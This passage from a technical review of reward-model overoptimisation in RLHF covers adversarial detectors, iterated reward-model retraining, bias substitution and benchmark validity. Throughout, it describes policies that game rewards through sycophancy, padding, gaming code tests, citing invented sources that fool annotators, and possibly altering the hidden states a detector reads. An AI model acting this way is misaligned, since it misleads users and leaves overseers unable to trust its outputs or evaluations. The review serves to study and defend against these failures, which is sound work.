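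ARA has some protection against this outcome, because a response must also satisfy the reward model. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues combined a frozen detector with a reward for solving arithmetic puzzles, and after 150 updates the policy solved at least 96% of them honestly. But those puzzles had checkable answers, whereas ARA's reward model can itself be exploited. In the Llama-2 experiments, true performance under plain PPO began to fall after about 1,000 steps on code, 3,500 on length and 4,000 on sycophancy. Under ARA, true performance stayed much closer to the proxy reward for the rest of each run. This shows that the decline came later or was smaller, but not that the frozen detector would keep working indefinitely. Periodically restarting the attacker against the current detector would test this directly.

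### Transfer between kinds of exploit

An attacker that learns one kind of exploit also picks up others. In the Llama-2 experiments, training an attacker only to game code tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one only on sycophancy raised its code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Detection transfers less evenly. The table shows each detector's AUC, followed by the behaviour of a policy trained with that detector. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random genuine response above a random exploit, so 0.5 is chance.

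| Detector trained on | AUC: sycophancy / length / code | Sycophancy | Average length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, plain PPO | | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| No detector, KL penalty | | 58.3% | 268 tokens | 48.5% |
| Sycophancy | 0.82 / 0.77 / 0.58 | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length | 0.75 / 0.79 / 0.55 | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.84 | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |
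| All three | | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

Sycophancy and padding occupy nearly the same region of the reward model's representation, and a detector trained on either one works well on both. Code gaming forms a separate cluster. Beigi and colleagues describe the transfer to code as weaker but still meaningful, since a detector trained on sycophancy reduced gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. But a KL penalty with no detector reduced it to 48.5%, and ARA's second stage includes a KL penalty, which may explain the reduction. Scaling rewards down also strengthens that penalty relative to the reward, even if the detector's scores are close to random. A control run with the detector's scores shuffled among responses would show whether anything transfers to code. On these figures, a developer can expect one detector to cover closely related exploits, but needs an attacker trained on the task itself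 to guard against an unrelated one.

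## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Adv-RM and ARA train a separate attacker to find a reward model's errors, but training an ordinary policy also exposes errors. Developers make use of these in iterated RLHF, where they collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, train the policy again, and repeat.

### Why a frozen reward model goes stale

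In standard RLHF, the reward model learns from the reference policy's responses and then scores responses from a policy that moves steadily away from the reference policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that collecting more comparisons of the reference policy's responses may not fix this. If a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, training makes it most accurate on the responses that are common in its data, and the best fit to the reference policy's responses is usually not the best fit to the current policy's.

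Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length L in words and equals −((L − 300)/100)², so 300 words is ideal. Suppose also that the reward model can fit only a straight line. If the answers in its training data range evenly from 100 to 300 words, the best-fitting line rises by 2 points per 100 words, and the policy learns to write longer and longer answers. Once those answers range evenly from 300 to 500 words, the best-fitting line falls by 2 points per 100 words. Adding more training answers below 300 words would not reveal this decline, however many were added. A reward model retrained on only the new answers would reward ever shorter ones. If it is trained on both sets equally, the best-fitting line is flat, so it rewards neither longer nor shorter answers.

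Ackermann and colleagues try to update the reward model without new labels. They retrain it on the original comparisons, multiplying the loss on each pair by

w = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x) / (π_ref(y₁|x) · π_ref(y₂|x)),

so that pairs the current policy is likely to produce count for more. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy beat the human-written summary 62.9% of the time under PPO, according to a gold reward model, and 73.6% of the time with this method.

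The weights probably explain only a small part of this gain. For long texts, the weights vary so widely that Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely then counts at most about 1.1 times as much. After each retraining, the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original reference. In a test with a single random seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Some of the remaining gain may come from switching to a second reward model with different chance errors.

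### Early experiments with frozen reward models

The first evidence that reward models need updating came from video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents from comparisons of one- to two-second video clips, and the reward model kept learning from new comparisons as the agent improved. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

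In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took the reward model from their most successful run on each of nine games, after it had learned from thousands of comparisons. They then froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose as the game score collapsed. The frozen reward model had learned from one agent's mistakes, and the new agent probably made different ones. When the reward model kept learning, agents exploited it only temporarily, because new labels lowered the predicted reward for an exploit once it became common.

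*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the iterated approach for language models to 2022 work by Bai and colleagues on a helpful and harmless assistant. Bai and colleagues collected new human comparisons because their reward model was unreliable among high-scoring responses, where it had little data. They restarted each round from the supervised fine-tuned model.

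Updating reward models repeatedly now seems to be normal practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that developers who use RLHF in production keep updating the preference data and the reward models. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) cites the Llama 2 and Gemini reports as examples. The controlled evidence comes from much smaller models.

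### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF on instructions from AlpacaFarm. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model was the 7-billion-parameter model used by Coste and colleagues. In each round, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions with the latest policy, used the gold model to label the better one, and trained a new reward model on these labels. They then ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They used eight random seeds for most settings.

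A developer has to decide what to carry forward from one round to the next:

| Decision | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | All rounds; the latest round only; a sample from every round, with the total held at 1,000 |
| Reward for the policy | The latest reward model; the mean or minimum of all rounds' reward models; one network with their averaged weights |
| Starting point for the policy | The reference policy; the previous round's policy; a blend of the weights with which the previous round started and ended |

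The most reliable combination was to pool all the comparisons and restart the policy from the reference. With this approach, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed in every round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence and became negative, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. One likely reason for the smaller gains is that each round adds proportionally less data, since the second doubles the number of comparisons and the fourth adds only a third.

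Retraining helps partly because the responses are newer and partly because there are more of them. Training the reward model on only the latest round's 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, was enough to prevent the collapse at high KL divergence. Pooling all the rounds raised gold reward further, mainly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from every round while keeping the total at 1,000 was only slightly better than using the latest round, so most of the extra gain from pooling probably came from having more data. That gain may be unusually large because 1,000 comparisons are fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance.

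Combining the reward models helped less. With 70 million parameters, no combination clearly beat the latest reward model on its own. With 160 million, the mean and the minimum both improved considerably, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from pooled data.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, since averages can hide errors among the highest scores. In each round, the two distributions grew more alike as the policy approached responses like those in the reward model's training data, then diverged again as it moved beyond them. Retraining therefore shifts the range in which the reward model is reliable, but the policy can still leave that range.

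### Policies that never recover

The choice of starting policy for each round had the most lasting effect. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that sampled comparisons the same way but restarted from the reference improved every round. Blending the weights led to steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds did not recover.

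Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that long training had made the policy's responses much less varied. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses that a policy produces. If an overoptimised policy gives a good response once in a million attempts, and a round of training samples 200,000 responses, there is an 82% chance that the round contains no good response to reinforce. The new comparisons are also less useful, because the reward model learns little about good responses from comparing two nearly identical bad ones.

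Ackermann and colleagues also continued from the previous policy at every stage, and their policy still improved, but their KL penalty was 500 times as large (β = 0.05), which probably kept each stage from doing much damage. A developer who continues training therefore needs to stop each round early enough, but the proxy reward does not show when to stop. Restarting from the reference avoids this problem, but it requires repeating the policy's training in every round and limits how far the policy can eventually improve.

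### Reward models that are too simple

Even with correct labels, retraining can fail if the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences. Like the straight line fitted to answer lengths, the model may fix an error in one place but create another elsewhere, which the policy then exploits. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. In a small simulation, standard iterated training first approached the best behaviour and then drifted away from it. The drift was most likely when the reward model had too few parameters, and a larger model helped substantially.

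Their remedy makes the policy take account of how its responses will change the next reward model. If a reward model trains on a response's true quality U by minimising squared error, one small step changes the response's score r by roughly

−η · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where η is the step size and ∇r shows how the score depends on the reward model's parameters. The change is negative for an overrated response. Gauthier and colleagues add a multiple of it to the reward, so that the policy avoids responses whose scores are about to fall.

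Because U is unknown in practice, they estimate the change from the last two versions of the reward model, in effect assuming that the latest correction did not go far enough. For example, if retraining lowered a padded answer's score from 2.0 to 1.5 and the multiple is 1, the policy receives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0.

The researchers tested a version of this for pairwise comparisons on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, with another language model supplying the preference labels. They trained only the reward model's output layer, which left it little capacity to adapt. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, the policy with the estimated correction won 242 comparisons against standard iterated training, lost 201 and tied 374. This advantage is small but probably not due to chance (p = 0.03). A version that looked up the labelling model's true preferences when choosing responses won 440 and lost 256,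 but a developer would not have access to those preferences.

### Updating the reward model within a run

A policy can begin to exploit a reward model long before a round ends, so *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both models at every training step. Hong, Yan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on maths problems with GRPO. The reward model is the same size. It takes the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution as input, and estimates whether the solution is correct.

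With the reward model frozen, the policy collapsed around step 120. Its training reward jumped to nearly 1, while its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%. Final accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 54.6% before training. When the reward model was updated jointly with the policy, training reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

The trusted labels come from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference. When the program accepts a solution, it is right 96% of the time, but it recognises only 63% of correct solutions because it often fails to read an unusual format. Of the solutions it rejected in one test, 28% were in fact correct. Cooper therefore trusts the program's acceptances much more than its rejections:

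1. The program picks out a correct solution from the 16 that the policy wrote for a problem.
2. A language model rewrites this solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the new answer does not match the reference.
3. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewritten version.

The wrong solutions are thus not the policy's own exploits. The method may work anyway because the two solutions in a pair should be similar in style and length, so the reward model can distinguish them by little except the answer. The reward model's accuracy on a general test stayed at about 89.7% during training, so the updates probably helped mainly on the current policy's solutions.

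Cooper also needs a checker that could serve as the reward by itself. Training with Math-Verify alone gave an average accuracy of 57.5% across five maths benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for Cooper. The experiment is good evidence that updating the reward model can prevent a collapse, but it improved accuracy only slightly over training with the checker alone.

### Giving the reward model access to the policy's internal state

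*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, which updates the reward model during a run without outside labels. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as the text of its response. Huang, Xia and colleagues reason that hidden states change as the policy changes, and that in the deeper layers, two responses with the same preference label have more similar hidden states than two with different labels.

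The reward model reads the text and forms its usual embedding. An added attention layer uses this embedding to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states and produces a second embedding. The score comes from a weighted average of the two, which starts with all the weight on the original embedding and gradually shifts towards the new one. After each policy update, the reward model trains to widen the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group. Only the attention and output layers change, so the updates take little compute.

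The table compares RLOO with and without R2M. The dialogue columns give win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.

| Method | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B | Dialogue, Llama3-8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| RLOO, frozen reward model | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| RLOO, only the output layer updated | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| RLOO with R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

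The hidden states do seem to matter. When the researchers replaced them with random noise, the Llama policy's win rate dropped to 25.4%, below its win rate with the frozen reward model. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy.

But the training pairs get their labels from the reward model's own scores. If the highest-scoring response in a group is an exploit, the update teaches the reward model to prefer it more strongly. Huang and colleagues add a term to the loss that could make this worse. The term is meant to widen the gaps between scores, but it first divides the scores by their standard deviation, so scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 incur the same loss as 10, 20, 30 and 40. The loss falls when a single response's score stands out from the rest, even if the response doesn't merit that score.

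The policy might also learn to change the hidden states that the reward model reads, just as a policy learned to change the activations read by Wong and colleagues' detectors. The R2M policies moved further from the reference than those trained with RLOO alone and were still better at the end of training. The experiments did not measure quality during training, so they do not show whether it had already begun to fall by the end.

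### Labels that share the policy's error

Simulations of iterated RLHF leave out its most serious weakness, which is that human annotators can be wrong about the same responses as the reward model. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model both labels the new comparisons and evaluates the final policy, so the labels are by definition correct for every new exploit.

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer. A plain, correct answer has a true quality of 0. A repetitive answer and one that backs a false claim with an invented source both have a true quality of −2. Annotators notice repetition and prefer the plain answer to the repetitive one 88% of the time. But they do not look up sources, and they prefer the answer with the invented source to the plain one 73% of the time. The table shows the optimal policy at β = 0.5 through two rounds of retraining, with the KL penalty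 always measured from the reference policy.

| | Plain | Repetitive | Invented source | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.20 |
| First reward model's scores | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Policy trained on them | 24% | 72% | 4% | −1.52 |
| Scores after the first retraining | 0 | −2 | 1 | |
| Policy trained on them | 71% | under 0.1% | 29% | −0.58 |
| Scores after the second retraining | 0 | −2 | 1 | |
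| Policy trained on them | 71% | under 0.1% | 29% | −0.58 |

The first retraining almost eliminates repetition and recovers most of the lost quality. It also raises the score for invented sources, because annotators like them even more than the first reward model predicted. The second retraining changes nothing, since the annotators make the same judgement. The policy is still worse than the reference, but the same annotators would prefer it, so testing it with them would not reveal the problem.

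Retraining also makes the mistaken score look more reliable. If each round collects 1,000 pairs of the latest policy's answers, about 17 pairs in the first round compare an answer with an invented source to a plain answer, and about 412 do in the second. Estimated from these pairs alone, the score's standard error falls from 0.55 to 0.11. A pessimistic method that discounts uncertain scores would therefore penalise invented sources less after each round. Gauthier and colleagues' proposed correction would even reward invented sources after the first retraining, because the score for them has just risen.

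Ibarz and colleagues saw human labels mislead an agent in a similar way. Annotators wanted to encourage the agent when it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, so they preferred clips of that behaviour. The reward model learned to assign high reward to those movements themselves, and the agent got stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, human labels gave clearly worse results than labels calculated from the game score.

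Replacing human labels with synthetic ones carries the same risk. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses with synthetic labels. The method did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in three of four comparisons, including 72.8% against 80.5% for a Qwen2.5 policy on summaries. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that alternates between updating the policy and the reward model. Its reward model became slightly worse when it learned only from comparisons between versions of the policy.

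A small number of labels made with more care could expose an error like the invented sources. If annotators who looked up the sources preferred the plain answer 88% of the time, they would choose it in about 18 of 20 pairs, compared with about 5 for the original annotators. The developer would still have to know to check the sources.

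## Whether the usual tests can show that a defence works

In the example of the invented sources, retraining removed one bias and strengthened another, and the annotators who supplied the labels would have approved of the result. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study a similar shift after a simpler repair in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They argue that removing one known bias from the reward, such as a preference for length, can lead the policy to exploit another feature without changing the scores that developers usually check.

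### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Reward models usually have several biases at once, and the features they favour tend to be correlated. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which reward models gave the same answer a higher score when the stated confidence was higher. They also cite evidence that language models write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they hedge and elaborate.

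Suppose a reward model favours both length and confidence. The reward for length then encourages hedged answers, which partly offsets the reward for confidence. If the developer subtracts the reward for length, this offset disappears and the policy learns to sound more certain.

Sycophancy is also correlated with shorter responses. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore also encourage sycophancy.

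### A length penalty under GRPO

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO for 600 steps, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a KL penalty of β = 0.02. They subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and ran four random seeds for each λ of 0, 4 and 8. They tested the policies on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and on open-ended trivia questions (TriviaQA), where the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

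| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of a correct answer | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the later changes. At λ = 8, the changes in length, open-ended accuracy, confidence and AUC were all statistically significant. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly.

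A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success. But the evidence that optimisation shifted to confidence is weaker than the evidence that accuracy suffered. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between confidence and open-ended accuracy widened from 24 points to 43, and about four fifths of that increase came from lower accuracy. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The researchers did not measure whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, or whether the policy refused more questions. The pressure to be brief may have reduced accuracy directly. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

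Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues, who trained policies with PPO and the same kind of length penalty. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining exploit was excessive refusal, which a length penalty does not discourage.

### Four outcomes with the same test scores

Developers often evaluate a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can reliably show whether the repair removed a bias rather than relocating it or overcorrecting for it, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set.

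A small example, adapted from their proof, shows why. Each response has a length, a confidence and an accuracy, all normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. True quality is accuracy alone. The reward model's score is length + confidence + accuracy, and the developer removes length from it. The three features are independent in the test set, so removing length raises the share of correctly ranked pairs from 70% to 75%.

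The effect on training depends on how the features are correlated in the reference policy's responses. At β = 1, rewarding a feature raises its average by 1 and any other feature's average by the correlation between the two. The table compares policies trained on the original and edited rewards, starting from four reference policies. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated in all four.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Confidence, original → edited | Accuracy, original → edited | Outcome |
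|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Bias relocated, but quality rises |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.25 → 1.0 | Bias relocated, and quality falls |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same test set, so each shows the same improvement from 70% to 75%. Quality falls in the last two rows because the reference policy's longer responses were more accurate, so rewarding length had also been raising accuracy.

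The theorem shows that test scores can mislead, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the test responses come from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If they come from the reference policy itself, a developer can weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what training would do. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives, which is also when overoptimisation is most likely.

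Lamparth and colleagues also define relocation broadly, counting any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. In their proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, so removing the reward for length also lowers confidence, yet they classify the result as bias substitution. (The table reverses that correlation so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment.) A developer should therefore check the direction of a change before treating it as a new bias.

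Ranking accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but affects training as much as halving β. A benchmark that measures only ranking therefore can't detect any benefit from applying a sigmoid to the centred reward.

### Testing the trained policy's responses

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a different test is sufficient. The developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the edited reward, then compares their responses. If true quality rises and no other spurious feature changes, the edit succeeded. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but in practice it is hard to measure true quality and list the spurious features. The test can rule out relocation only to features the developer tracks.

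The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy after best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement learning run. They also recommend using two reference policies from different model families and reporting how much the edit changes the spread of scores. If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with the edit at partial strength. If some partial strength helps, the full edit was too strong. If none does, the edit removed information the reward needed.

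A re-evaluation of a published correction for length bias shows how much a test's result can depend on which responses it compares. The method fits a curve for reward against length across many prompts and subtracts it. Across all responses, this reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

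When choosing among 64 responses, the corrected reward models did significantly worse than the originals in two of the five cases and significantly better in two. These differences were small, with win rates between 48% and 51%. One of the two that did worse also chose correct answers to school maths problems less often after the correction, with its accuracy falling from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### Evidence from 30 published mitigations

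Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

- In five works, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of them the evidence comes only from the re-evaluation by Lamparth and colleagues.
- Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features.
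- Thirteen did not measure the effect on policy quality, or did not separate it from other changes.

In one of the failures, researchers balanced the preference data so that length no longer predicted the label. PPO then shortened the policy's average response from 198 tokens to 125. GPT-4o judged the shorter responses better than the unmitigated policy's responses in 25% of comparisons and worse in 45%.

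The survey mostly shows that evidence is missing, not that methods failed. RRM and the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues are among the twelve, and the sigmoid method of Fu and colleagues is among the thirteen. No surveyed work measured how much confidence the trained policy's responses express, even though a length penalty discourages hedging.

The impossibility theorem directly covers edits that reduce a reward's dependence on one named feature, such as a length penalty, a correction for length bias, or a penalty based on a probe that detects sycophancy. It extends to the same kind of edit applied to DPO's implicit reward. Most of the defences in the preceding sections, including saturation, ensembles, information bottlenecks and adversarial retraining, change the reward more broadly, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy.

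The analogy is still useful because any change to the reward changes which responses the policy learns to give, and a fixed test set may not contain the new ones. The recommended test does not rely on the analogy, since it only compares two policies, however the developer trained them.

### Reward-model benchmarks

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes a full training run as the best test of a reward model, but a prohibitively expensive one. Developers therefore use fixed benchmarks, which measure how often a reward model prefers the better response in prepared comparisons.

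Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the quality of the optimised policies. Results in *RewardBench 2* (2025) suggest that benchmarks can identify poor reward models but not rank the better ones. PPO produced similarly good policies with all reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on its benchmark, and only the lowest scores roughly predicted worse results. Policy quality dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. This supports the theorem's implication that a reward model's usefulness depends on the reference policy.

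*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also describes the correlation between accuracy and policy quality as positive but weak. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the researchers trained ten reward models on data with varying label noise and used other reward models as the gold standard. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. These figures are fairly high for a correlation described as weak, perhaps because varying the noise made the reward models easier to rank than carefully trained ones would be. Even so, reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality, and adding responses per prompt to the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

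A relationship between benchmark scores and policy quality can also be hard to detect when the scores fall in a narrow range. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. Their accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with policy quality. A score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

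These results suggest that a better benchmark can predict policy quality well, at least for particular tasks. They may be optimistic, because researchers who propose a benchmark also choose the policies and tasks used to validate it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its own benchmark predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

Kim and colleagues make three proposals for designing benchmarks:

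- The chosen and rejected responses should differ as little as possible except in correctness, so that a reward model can't pick the right one by its length or style.
- Each reward model should face many comparisons across a wide range of good and bad responses, since a policy in training explores far more than one alternative.
- The responses should come from a variety of language models, because a reward model has to score many kinds of text.

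They also warn against choosing a benchmark only for how well it predicts overoptimisation. Benchmarks with an extremely high correlation with overoptimisation were worse at predicting some measures of the final policy's performance, probably because a reward model can avoid causing a decline without producing a good policy. For example, a reward model that scores every response the same never causes overoptimisation, but it gives the policy nothing to learn from.

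### Errors in gold models and judges

Testing the trained policy's responses still requires some measure of their quality. Coste and colleagues explain that researchers usually choose a gold reward model much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for any network to capture fully. The difference in size reproduces errors that come from a proxy's limited capacity, but not errors that both networks learn from similar pretraining or from the same bias in human labels.

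An effective defence can look worse than no defence if the gold model shares the proxy's errors. Suppose padding an answer lowers its true quality by 1 point, but the gold model overrates padded answers by 1.5 points and the proxy overrates them by 3. Padding then raises the gold reward by 0.5 and the proxy reward by 2, so it looks like an improvement. A defence that stopped the padding would raise true quality but lower the gold reward.

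Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses, because text that fools the reward model may fool them too. Lamparth and colleagues describe a training run in which a weak language model checked responses against a list of criteria. Early in training, stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak model newly credited as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on responses from a policy trained against a similar judge.

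Correcting for length solves only part of the problem. On AlpacaEval, one language model's length-corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on whether it was told to write shorter or longer answers. That range is much wider than the 0.6-point difference Hong and colleagues reported between their policies, whose responses differed greatly in length.

LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations* used human votes instead. The researchers used DPO to train a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama policy for each of nine reward models. Each reward model chose a response to each of 8,000 prompts, from an average of 16 candidates per prompt. People then compared the finished policies without knowing which was which. Their 12,190 votes avoid errors that a gold model would share with the proxy, but people can also be wrong. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which RLHF taught policies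 to persuade hurried evaluators with invented or selective evidence, which raised human approval but barely changed correctness.

### Runs that stop near the peak

A test can also fail because the policy has not trained for long enough. Early in training, most reward models improve the policy, and the differences between them become clear only after the weaker ones have passed their peaks. The table applies the reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues, R(d) = d(a − b·log d), to three invented reward models.

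| Reward model | a | b | Gain at 4 nats | Gain at 100 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.01 |

At 4 nats the three reward models differ little, and C is slightly ahead. At 100 nats B has the largest gain, and C has lost almost all of its gain. Choosing by a short run would therefore have picked the reward model that does worst under longer optimization. This may also help explain why *RewardBench 2* found such similar policies across a wide range of scores, since PPO runs that stop before the decline would not show how the reward models differ after it.

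The short runs that Lamparth and colleagues recommend have the same limitation. They can reveal a bias that changes early in training, as in the length experiment, but not how a defence performs under stronger optimisation. To test that, a developer has to measure quality at several levels of KL divergence and keep training until quality falls. If quality is still rising when training stops, the run gives only a lower limit on how much optimisation the reward can withstand.
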